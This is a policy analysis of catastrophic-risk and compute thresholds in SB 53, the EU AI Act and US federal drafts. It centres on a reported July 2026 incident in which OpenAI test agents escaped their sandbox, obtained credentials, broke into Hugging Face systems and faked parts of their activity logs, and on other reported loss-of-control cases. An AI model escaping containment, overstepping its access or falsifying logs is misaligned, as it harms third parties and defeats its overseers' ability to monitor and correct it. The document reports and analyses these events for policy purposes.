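Whistleblower protection also depends on the cutoff. The Act protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe they are disclosing a violation of the Act or a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who expects a model to injure no more than 30 people would have to rely on a violation of the Act or on California's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell,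 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing eligibility. One of the changes between July and September removed contractors.

Incident reporting depends less on the cutoff, but legislators considerably narrowed the reporting rules over the same two months. The table applies both versions of the rules to the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

| Type of incident | Harm required in July 2025 | Harm required as enacted | Hugging Face break-in |
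|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of, or unauthorised access to, model weights | None | Death or bodily injury | No injury reported |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises | More than 100 people or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people or more than $1 billion | Nothing on this scale reported |
| Loss of control of a model | Death, bodily injury or damage to rights in money or property | Death or bodily injury | Control lost, but no injury reported |
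| Deception of the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit it | None | No actual harm, but the deception must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety restrictions reduced or disabled. The models found an unknown flaw in the software connecting their isolated test environment to the internet, and escaped through it. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, obtained credentials, took over outside computing resources and entered parts of Hugging Face's production systems. *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper that the Assembly's privacy committee and its select committee on cybersecurity prepared for the August hearing, gives this account and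 cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July.

The reported harm was to data and computer systems. Hugging Face found that the agents accessed five customer datasets but did not affect its other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. His statement is clearly right for three of the four types of incident, since nobody reported an injury or losses near $1 billion. It is less clear for the fourth, deception, because an independent investigation published in late August, after Snow had spoken, found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity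 logs.

The exception for tests does not clearly apply either. It covers only deception, and only when the test was "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, so falsified logs would fall outside the exception unless the test was also meant to elicit them. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exception more broadly, saying that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

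The stronger argument against reporting is that the deception must demonstrate a "materially increased" risk of a catastrophe. Models that can escape a test, break into another company and falsify their records make a billion-dollar cyberattack easier to imagine, but OpenAI could reasonably have argued either way about whether the deception itself demonstrated that risk. The background paper would not have helped legislators decide, because it described reportable incidents only as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

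The July wording would probably have required a report, because it made a loss of control reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum amount. Taking over somebody else's computers plausibly does that. The committee described the later change as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", but the change also removed property damage from the loss-of-control category.

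A press release from Senator Wiener on the California Senate website gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, so readers could reasonably have expected the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. This is plausible, since that bill required reports of incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

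Guru told the hearing that Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those cases either.

### California's suit and the role of other law

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit alleges violations of California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. It also asks the court to end a public nuisance, which is an interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires 51 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

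Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

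Bonta wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the competition law. One defendant would need 400 violations to owe as much as SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation. For a company of OpenAI's size, the court orders could matter more than the fines.

The suit bears on the most common criticism of definitions like SB 53's, that they miss diffuse harm. They can miss slow injuries like those in the medical example, as well as many small thefts or a long series of break-ins, even when the total is enormous. Defenders can reply that SB 53 was not meant to replace other laws. The Act states that its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies, and according to Wiener's release, it creates no new liability for harm.

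Good evidence supports that reply. Boone reports that at least eight states had already sued OpenAI over claims that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to harm themselves or others. After the Hugging Face break-in, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records and warned that it may have violated state and federal law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026).

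Other laws are a weaker substitute for early warning. Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, the state learned of many of them only because it investigated after a well-publicised attack. SB 53's findings state that incident reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", and a report that is due only after somebody is hurt often comes too late for that. *Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and twelve others, calls on California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

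The Office of Emergency Services has defended a narrower approach, with its spokesperson telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to require a report of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. This concern is fair, because an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook an important one. But the state could exclude trivial incidents without making injury a condition for reporting.

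In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to serious incidents during training and evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI's proposed definition would cover conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This would include the Hugging Face break-in without anyone having to estimate the damage. It would also include a model that broke into a small firm and read one confidential file, so the state would have to judge how serious each incident was after receiving the report.

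## Bills that use the same numbers to block models or limit liability

SB 53 uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion to set which risks a large developer must assess and describe in public. A developer that can't tell whether an accident with its model would injure 40 people or 60 can still describe the risk by writing a few more pages. Anthropic used the same figures in a draft federal bill to set when the government may stop a model. Under that bill, the same uncertainty would make it harder for the government to act, because it could get an order only by showing that the harm would exceed the cutoff.

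Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October 2026, and Anthropic confirmed the same day that it was circulating the text, according to The News International. The draft grew out of the company's Advanced AI Framework, a policy proposal from June, when Anthropic argued that it was time to "go beyond transparency" to binding rules, as Quartz (2026) reported. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the bill's requirements would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The draft therefore took a cutoff from a law that required little new of the leading companies and attached it to a power to take their products off the market.

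### The path from evaluator to judge

The procedure starts with an independent evaluator registered with the Commerce Department. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the developer may pay the evaluator as long as the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Department within 72 hours of completing its assessment.

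The Department must then petition the US District Court for the District of Columbia, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (2026) says the Department must make its own detailed case rather than just forward the evaluator's finding, and the judge decides every question "without deference" to the Department or the evaluator.

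The Department would have to establish three things together:

- The risk is foreseeable and imminent.
- It involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- It comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control.

California's list of causes also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and certain crimes. If press accounts of the Anthropic draft are accurate, the Department could not block a model for helping people make nerve gas, no matter how many people the gas could kill, unless the danger also involved a cyberattack or an escape from control.

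The draft sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who can certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company. If so, a lenient evaluator would weaken every later step, because the Department would have little other evidence to show the judge.

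The judge must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, to users and to the public. Hashim reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge who had just found an imminent danger to more than 50 people would probably consider that harm anyway, but the developer's lawyers could argue that Congress had listed what the judge must weigh and had not included it.

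### What "imminent" adds to the number

SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material". A requirement that a risk be imminent concerns timing, which safety tests don't measure. An evaluator may find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but the test can't show whether anyone is about to try.

Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each month that somebody uses the model in an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 200 deaths a month, about four times the cutoff. The developer could still argue that no attack is imminent, since there is a 98 percent chance that the next month will pass without one. It could make the same argument every month, even though the chance of at least one attack over three years is about 52 percent (1 − 0.98^36, if the months are independent).

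A court might instead decide that the public is in imminent danger as soon as the model is available, no matter when the attack would happen. The government would have a much stronger case under that reading, but it would have to persuade the judge quickly to adopt it.

An attack that kills 10,000 people would exceed every proposed cutoff, so lowering the casualty figure would not help in this example. The dispute would be about timing and proof. The size of the cutoff matters more for cyberattacks, where the likely damage could be $300 million or $3 billion depending on which systems fail.

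Much of the criticism in the press was nevertheless about size. TechSpot joked that causing $999 million of damage and killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Huxiu, a Chinese business news site, made a more substantial point. Its *Anthropic被曝向美国国会议员递交前沿AI安全法案草案，拟将叫停前沿模型权力纳入联邦法院程序* (2026) observes that no publicly disclosed AI safety incident has been large enough to meet the threshold. The power could still be used, because the draft covers threatened harm and so could apply to a model that hasn't yet hurt anyone. But the Department would have no past incident of that size to cite when it tried to convince a judge that a model threatened such harm.

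The Department could have used the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, as evidence of what OpenAI's models might do next. But it would still have needed to show that a far larger attack was foreseeable and imminent.

### Whether the draft would make a model harder to stop

Hashim says the draft arguably makes it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. This is a stronger criticism than saying the new power is too weak, and whether it holds depends on which existing powers the draft would remove.

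Anthropic's draft would override state laws on public disclosure, third-party evaluation and incident reporting, including the California and New York laws that use the same 50-person figure. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would override much the same laws. Anthropic's draft goes further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risk. If it had been law when California sued OpenAI in November, the company could have argued that the court had no power to suspend a model over such risk, even if the state's consumer-protection claims went ahead.

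The effect on federal powers is less clear. According to TechSpot, no other US department, agency or office could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use. But in a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, wrote that the power would not replace "the government's other national security authorities or export controls".

These two accounts matter because the government has already used export controls to stop a model. After the Trump administration sent Anthropic an export control directive, the company took its Mythos and Fable 5 models offline for everybody. Mowshowitz calls that use of the controls "terrible" and ad hoc, and says it damaged relations with American allies. On Cimino's account, the government could do the same again. If the ban on action by other agencies covers export controls, the draft would remove the only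 power that has taken a frontier model off the market and replace it with a court petition.

The company had its own reasons to want that ban. Huxiu traces the ban to Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for surveillance and lethal weapons. The government then barred the company's products from its systems and labelled it a national security risk, and Anthropic eventually won in court. When the June framework came out, The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was still fighting that case and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fear of a vindictive shutdown is therefore reasonable, although investors share it.

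The threshold matters more when only one agency can act. SB 53's definition of catastrophe excludes a risk to 40 people, but every other law can still apply to that risk. If a statute allows only one way to stop a model, and that power depends on a similar threshold, the same risk could be too small to trigger it. Courts could still award damages afterwards, but nobody could use the Act to stop the model beforehand.

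### Anthropic's defence and what it agreed to change

Cimino answered the complaint about the cutoff by saying that the company had "pulled directly from existing standards in California law". This is true of the numbers but not of the list of causes. The precedent is a weak defence of using the numbers here, because California's legislature set the 50-casualty figure for a disclosure law and never decided that it was the right point at which to let a government stop a model.

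Reusing the figures had a practical advantage that Cimino did not mention. Legislators in two large states had already accepted them, and a company proposing a new number to Congress would have had to defend it. Mowshowitz describes the thresholds as a compromise between people worried about AI, who wanted lower ones, and industry, which wanted higher ones. He thinks the complaints that they were too high were always valid, but that the balance of power has shifted since the Hugging Face attack gave legislators a real example.

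Cimino argued that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the court procedure with how courts handle urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and conceded that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used".

Mowshowitz rejects the comparison because those are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. He also points out that federal workplace-safety law lets the government get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. He wants the government to be able to take a model down before arguing the case in court.

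A wrongful suspension of a few weeks could cost a leading developer hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and an administration could threaten a suspension to punish a company it disliked. But when the danger is imminent, wrongly delaying a suspension seems much worse, because a dangerous model could stay in use during litigation. A prompt court hearing after the suspension would still limit abuse.

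The only part of the draft that Anthropic firmly promised to rewrite was the part that overrides state law. According to Stanciuc, Cimino called that wording "not precise enough". He said a new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its own models. He said only that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds, and gave no alternative figure.

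Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, distanced himself from the text in December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* reports that he had not read it and that he said his team had exceeded its task by turning concepts into a complete document. He agreed that the language on state law was too broad, but said Anthropic's position on regulation had not changed. It is therefore unclear whether the company still wants a cutoff of 50 people for blocking a model.

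Huxiu reports that the June framework would apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. By Huxiu's count, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI qualify. The compute threshold is a tenth of California's, but the revenue and spending tests exclude most of the developers that the lower threshold would add. If a blocking law used the same triggers, the government could not use it against a small developer, even if that developer's model were as dangerous as Google's.

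### The Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act

The rival federal proposal began as a discussion draft dated 2 June 2026, after what LawAI describes as months of negotiation. Obernolte, a Republican, had long sought a Democrat to support a bill that overrode state AI laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Mythos, with its advanced hacking abilities, motivated her to join him. This history does not explain why the bill set its cutoff at 50 people.

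The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) defines catastrophic risk with California's two figures and most of its categories, and gives no reason for either figure. But it drops California's condition that the harm come from a single incident. A campaign of 2,000 break-ins costing $1 million each would therefore exceed the federal cutoff, though it would probably fall below California's.

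The June draft also lacks California's exclusion for lost share value. Because the draft counts damage to intangible property, a lawyer could argue that it covers a fall in share price. The draft is narrower on causation, since the harm must occur "as a result of" the model's conduct, whereas in California the model need only contribute materially. A developer whose model had solved only one of an attacker's problems would have a better defence under the federal wording.

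The draft keeps California's compute and large-developer thresholds for coverage, but it exempts any developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, was $50 million or less in the previous year. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, as in California, but each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. A large developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million.

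Incident reporting does not depend on the severity cutoff. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model within 15 days, with no minimum number of injuries or amount of loss. The break-in at Hugging Face would have qualified.

The cutoff has its strangest effect in the test that weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act took from the June draft. Benefits have no minimum size, but a harm counts as catastrophic only above 50 people or $1 billion. Read literally, the test would allow a model that will probably escape control and kill 40 people but will also save its users $10 million, because the 40 deaths are not a catastrophic risk and so are left out of the comparison. An evaluator would surely object, but would have to base the objection on another part of the statute.

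Between June and July, the sponsors kept the severity figures but changed the rest of the structure. The FRONTIER Act replaced the yearly revenue tests with tests that cover 36 months and also count spending on AI. It also provides for emergency orders to suspend a model, while the June draft's table of contents lists no section on such orders.

| Text | Required likelihood | Use of the 50-person and $1 billion cutoff | Power to stop a model |
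|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Foreseeable and material | Sets the risks that large developers must assess and disclose | None for the state; a developer must follow its own framework |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Foreseeable and material | Sets the risks for disclosure and for assessment by licensed evaluators | No dedicated section |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Imminent, for emergency orders | As in the June draft, and also limits emergency orders | The Secretary of Commerce suspends the model for 45 or 90 days |
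| Anthropic draft, October 2026 | Foreseeable and imminent | Limits when the government may block a model | A federal judge decides, on a petition from the Commerce Department |

The FRONTIER Act and the Anthropic draft both combine the cutoff with the word "imminent", so the objection that imminence makes the standard harder to meet applies to both. The main difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary take the model off the market on a preliminary finding and collect better evidence during the suspension, whereas under the Anthropic draft the model stays available until a judge is persuaded.

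Hashim, who prefers the FRONTIER Act, says the Anthropic draft has better provisions on company security, on models that escape containment and on AI that automates AI research. But he objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. If the figure of 50 people or the word "imminent" proved wrong, only Congress could change it.

TechSpot reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a ban on superintelligent AI, with 20-year prison sentences for developers who ignore the rules. Such a ban need not depend on a forecast of deaths or damage, but it does require a workable definition of superintelligence, which may be no easier to apply than a casualty figure.

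### Numbers that decide who pays

Liability applies after the harm has happened, when someone can count the victims, so no one has to forecast the harm. But the exact threshold matters more, because the parties would be disputing actual injuries and financial losses.

The Anthropic draft does not use its cutoff to limit liability. Cimino said that the threshold "does not absolve companies of liability" and that the draft preserves state common law on the subject. Someone hurt in an accident with only three victims could still sue the developer.

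An earlier proposal would have given liability a much larger role. *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes a document attributed to Anthropic, although one participant asked for evidence that it was genuine. The quoted passage recommends "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", with the bill holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. SB 1047's severity cutoff would then have mattered mainly after a disaster, to determine whether the bill held a company responsible for it.

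The passage's argument is that legislators should not prescribe precautions, because catastrophes were still hypothetical and the industry was working out which precautions were best. Both claims were fair in 2024. But liability deters a company only up to what it can pay. A developer with $2 billion in assets that causes $20 billion of damage can lose at most a tenth of that amount, and after the largest catastrophes there may be nobody left to sue.

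A legislature could also use a cutoff to protect developers from claims over the largest disasters, perhaps in return for publishing safety reports. Supporters could argue that no company can insure against an unlimited loss. But the shield would perversely block claims when more people were hurt. If the law barred claims over incidents with more than 50 casualties, 50 injured people could sue, but one more injury would bar all their claims. A lower number would therefore help developers, whereas in SB 53 it would work against them.

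## Where the compute triggers came from

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only harm to which a frontier model contributes, so the severity cutoff matters only once a model has met the compute trigger. The Act covers a harmless model trained with slightly more than 10^26 operations, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 even if that model could help somebody kill a million people.

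The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations and the higher American one appeared within about six weeks of each other in late 2023, when training the largest models had taken roughly 10^25 operations. The European threshold was low enough to include those models, while no model had yet reached the American one.

### Estimating the size of a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training data, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The training software then works out how each parameter should change to reduce the error, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The total for a whole training run is therefore:

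training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large "dense" language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, so only those parameters are counted in the calculation.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta disclosed that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens:

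6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is almost four times the EU threshold but only 38 percent of the American one. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26.

A developer can also calculate compute from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they achieved. One of the Commission's examples uses Nvidia's H100 chip, which has a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, 100,000 of these chips would need about 23 days to perform 10^26 operations.

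The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30 percent. A developer that reports 9 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used as many as 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. But disagreements about which operations to include can change the total by much more than 30 percent.

For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission wants developers to count all the compute that contributes to a model's abilities, including compute used to generate private synthetic training data. In its example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the compute used to generate all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on one takes about six. If the samples are equally long, generating them takes 200 units of compute and training on the best ten takes 60, so a developer that counted only the training would miss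 more than three quarters of the total.

Developers may leave safety tests and failed experiments out of a model's compute total. They may also leave out the training of a larger model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one. This is a significant gap, because the smaller model can gain abilities from the larger one that took far more computing to develop than its own total includes.

### 10^26: a stopgap in a presidential order

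President Biden introduced the figure of 10^26 in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. The order required the Secretary of Commerce to define which models developers had to report to the federal government, and to update the definition regularly (Federal Register, 2023). Until the Secretary set a definition, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The reports had to cover training plans, how developers protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

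The section of the order that sets these numbers doesn't explain either one. The lower figure for biology suggests that the drafters thought a specialised model could be dangerous with a thousandth of the compute, but the section doesn't estimate the danger at either scale.

California's SB 1047 copied the order closely. Both measure compute in "integer or floating-point operations" and define a large computing cluster by the same network and computing speeds. The March 2024 version of the bill dropped the order's condition that the machines be in a single data centre, and its definition of a covered model did not include the order's lower threshold for biology.

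Senator Wiener explained the 10^26 threshold more fully than the order had. In a statement printed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), he estimated that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. Tests had found no hazardous capabilities in those models, but had found "warning signs" that substantially larger ones might have some. He thought it prudent to test any model above 10^26 operations before release, and wanted the threshold to exclude existing models but cover the next generation.

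This is a sensible reason for testing models of an untried size, but it implies the threshold should move as developers gain experience. If they test 50 models above 10^26 and find them all safe, that size is no longer untried. If they find dangerous abilities at 8 × 10^25, the threshold is too high.

Wiener's statement also included a strong argument against relying on compute. He noted that average performance rises predictably with compute, but performance on any individual task is harder to predict. Legislators worried about bioweapons or cyberattacks need to know how well models perform on particular tasks, where compute is less informative.

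The March 2024 bill partly dealt with this problem by also covering any model expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with 10^26 operations, so models that reached that level with less compute would still have been covered. But the committee asked who would choose the benchmarks and said the definition was unclear. The version that Newsom vetoed instead combined the compute threshold with a $100 million cost test.

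A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that compute thresholds would "become obsolete within a year". It also objected that the definition was both too broad and too narrow, because small models can be more dangerous than large ones.

By July 2025, legislators were defending the same threshold because the leading models had reached it, whereas Wiener had defended it 16 months earlier because no model had. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025), a draft finding in SB 53 justified 10^26 on the ground that it captured the current frontier.

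The July bill would also have let the Attorney General change the definition of a large developer after considering similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. Legislators evidently saw some value in matching other governments, which may explain why they kept 10^26 even though their reason for it had changed.

President Trump revoked the Biden order on 20 January 2025, but both versions of New York's RAISE Act still used the order's temporary figure of 10^26. Two large states therefore use that figure to determine which models they regulate.

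### 10^25: a threshold for the leading models

The EU's negotiators settled on a compute threshold late in their work on the AI Act. A Council of the EU paper compares the proposals that member states and the European Parliament had for general-purpose AI in 2023. The member states wanted specific rules for general-purpose systems that companies might use in high-risk applications, while Parliament wanted requirements for foundation models. Both aimed to divide responsibility fairly between the companies that build these models and those that use them.

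The think tank Bruegel proposed a stricter tier in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, which recommended placing the full set of duties only on "systemic" foundation models. Bruegel reasoned that the developers of these models would usually be larger and better able to afford compliance, and that a mistake by a small firm with few customers would do less damage. It suggested computing resources as one possible criterion because a developer knows them in advance. Its case for the stricter tier concerns the size of the company and its customer base more than what the model can do.

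The political agreement of 8 December 2023 included a tier of this kind. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) describes the result as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk. Fortune (2023) carried a Bloomberg report on an EU document under which officials would identify systemic risk by the computing power used in training.

The next day, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) welcomed the duties but complained that 10^25 was too high. To his knowledge, only GPT-4, potentially Gemini, and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. After a Commission press conference on the deal, Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act* still called it "completely unclear" who would have to follow the stricter rules.

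Article 51 of the final Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The Act defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models. It also says that a handful of companies develop models with systemic risk, and that a training run of this size costs tens of millions of euros.

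Officials have not explained in these documents why they chose 10^25 over, say, 5 × 10^24. The simplest explanation is that negotiators wanted to include GPT-4 and its closest rivals, and 10^25 was the nearest round number below the compute used to train them. This is an inference, but it fits the Commission's stated purpose and Hacker's short list.

The compute threshold is less decisive in Europe than in California. A developer whose model is above 10^25 can try to persuade the Commission, with evidence it must supply, that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also put a model that falls below the threshold in the stricter tier because of its abilities, number of users or access to tools. California's SB 53 has no equivalent of either provision.

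The possibility of an exemption becomes more important as models improve, because the Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise while the 10^25 threshold stays the same until someone changes it. Llama 3.1 405B was well above the threshold in 2024, but Meta could reasonably argue today that the model is far behind the leaders. Meta could not argue that good safeguards had removed the risk, because the Commission does not accept that as a reason for an exemption.

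### The Commission's 10^23 and one-third rules

In July 2025 the Commission added a lower threshold to decide which models are general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider has lighter duties, such as documenting the model, adopting a copyright policy and summarising the training data.

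The Commission started from a recital to the Act, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the legal articles. Under the recital, a model counts as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data. The Commission then estimated the training compute of eight widely used models of about that size. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23, and only one was clearly below 10^23.

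These examples also show that a smaller model can take more compute to train than a larger one. A language model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold because its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with 600 million parameters is above it because it was trained on 36 trillion.

The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the consultation draft had proposed 10^22. The Commission raised this tenfold after deciding that several models in its original sample were unrepresentative, because academic groups and nonprofits had trained them only for research. The number therefore depends heavily on which models the Commission chose to examine. But the Commission published its calculations, so anyone can check them and dispute the sample, which they cannot do for 10^25 or 10^26.

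The 10^23 threshold is also only an indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations does not qualify if it can only play chess, forecast the weather or transcribe speech, while an unusually versatile model below 10^23 can still qualify.

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model also becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, or further training on 5.2 trillion tokens. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

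The European Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more operations when the model is larger. It expects a modification of this size to change a model significantly, but it gives no evidence for choosing a third rather than a tenth. The Commission's *General FAQ* says the threshold is high enough that most companies that adapt models will not reach it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission's enforcement body, the AI Office, knew of no existing modification large enough to make a company the provider of a model with systemic risk.

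A small modification can be dangerous. The Biden order warned that people might remove the safeguards from models whose weights are public. Doing so can take far less computing than a third of the original training, so the one-third rule does not make someone who does it the model's provider.

| Threshold | Where it appears | Official reason for the number | Models of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None in the relevant section | None known above it |
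| 10^23, for biological sequence data | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | None in the relevant section | No estimate in the relevant section |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act, agreed December 2023 | To capture the most advanced models | GPT-4 and perhaps two or three others above it |
| 10^26 | SB 1047, March 2024 | Larger than any model yet trained | Largest at about 10^25 |
| 10^26 | SB 53, September 2025 | None in the Act; a July draft said it captured the current frontier | A few above it |
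| 10^23, for general-purpose models | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | Typical for a billion-parameter model trained on a large amount of data | Seven of eight sample models at or above it |

### The case for compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Heim and Koessler made an influential case for regulators using these numbers only to detect potentially risky models, which developers would then have to report and evaluate. The evaluation results would help determine which safeguards each model needed. The paper also called for regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

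The main advantage of a compute threshold is that developers can usually tell before training begins whether a model will pass it, because they have already reserved chips and planned a budget. They have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold, which may be before training has finished. Developers can't test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then thieves may be able to steal it or employees may already be using it.

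Training cost also rises with compute. If a run of 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of euros, a startup that spends €1 million on training can tell that it is below that threshold without paying for a study of whether its model could help make a weapon.

If compute is only a first filter, including a harmless model is a fairly minor mistake, because its developer has to notify an agency and run some tests. Missing a dangerous model is much worse, because people outside the company may never examine it. The most important objections to compute thresholds are therefore about the models they miss.

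### What compute misses

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that compute thresholds were likely to fail because the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing quickly. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* added that developers might game a threshold instead of reducing risk, and that existing models were unlikely to reach the current thresholds. The latter claim was plausible for 10^26 but not for 10^25, which Hacker believed GPT-4 had already passed.

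Suppose that every year, better training methods halve the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. A dangerous ability that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, so a model with that ability could be far below California's threshold.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards its successes. California counts the compute this uses, and the Commission's general rule should also include it. But an operation of reinforcement learning may improve a particular skill, such as hacking, by much more or much less than an operation of training to predict ordinary text, so two models with the same total could have very different abilities. A model released below 10^25 operations could also pass that threshold later, because the Commission treats a provider's further training as part of the same model.

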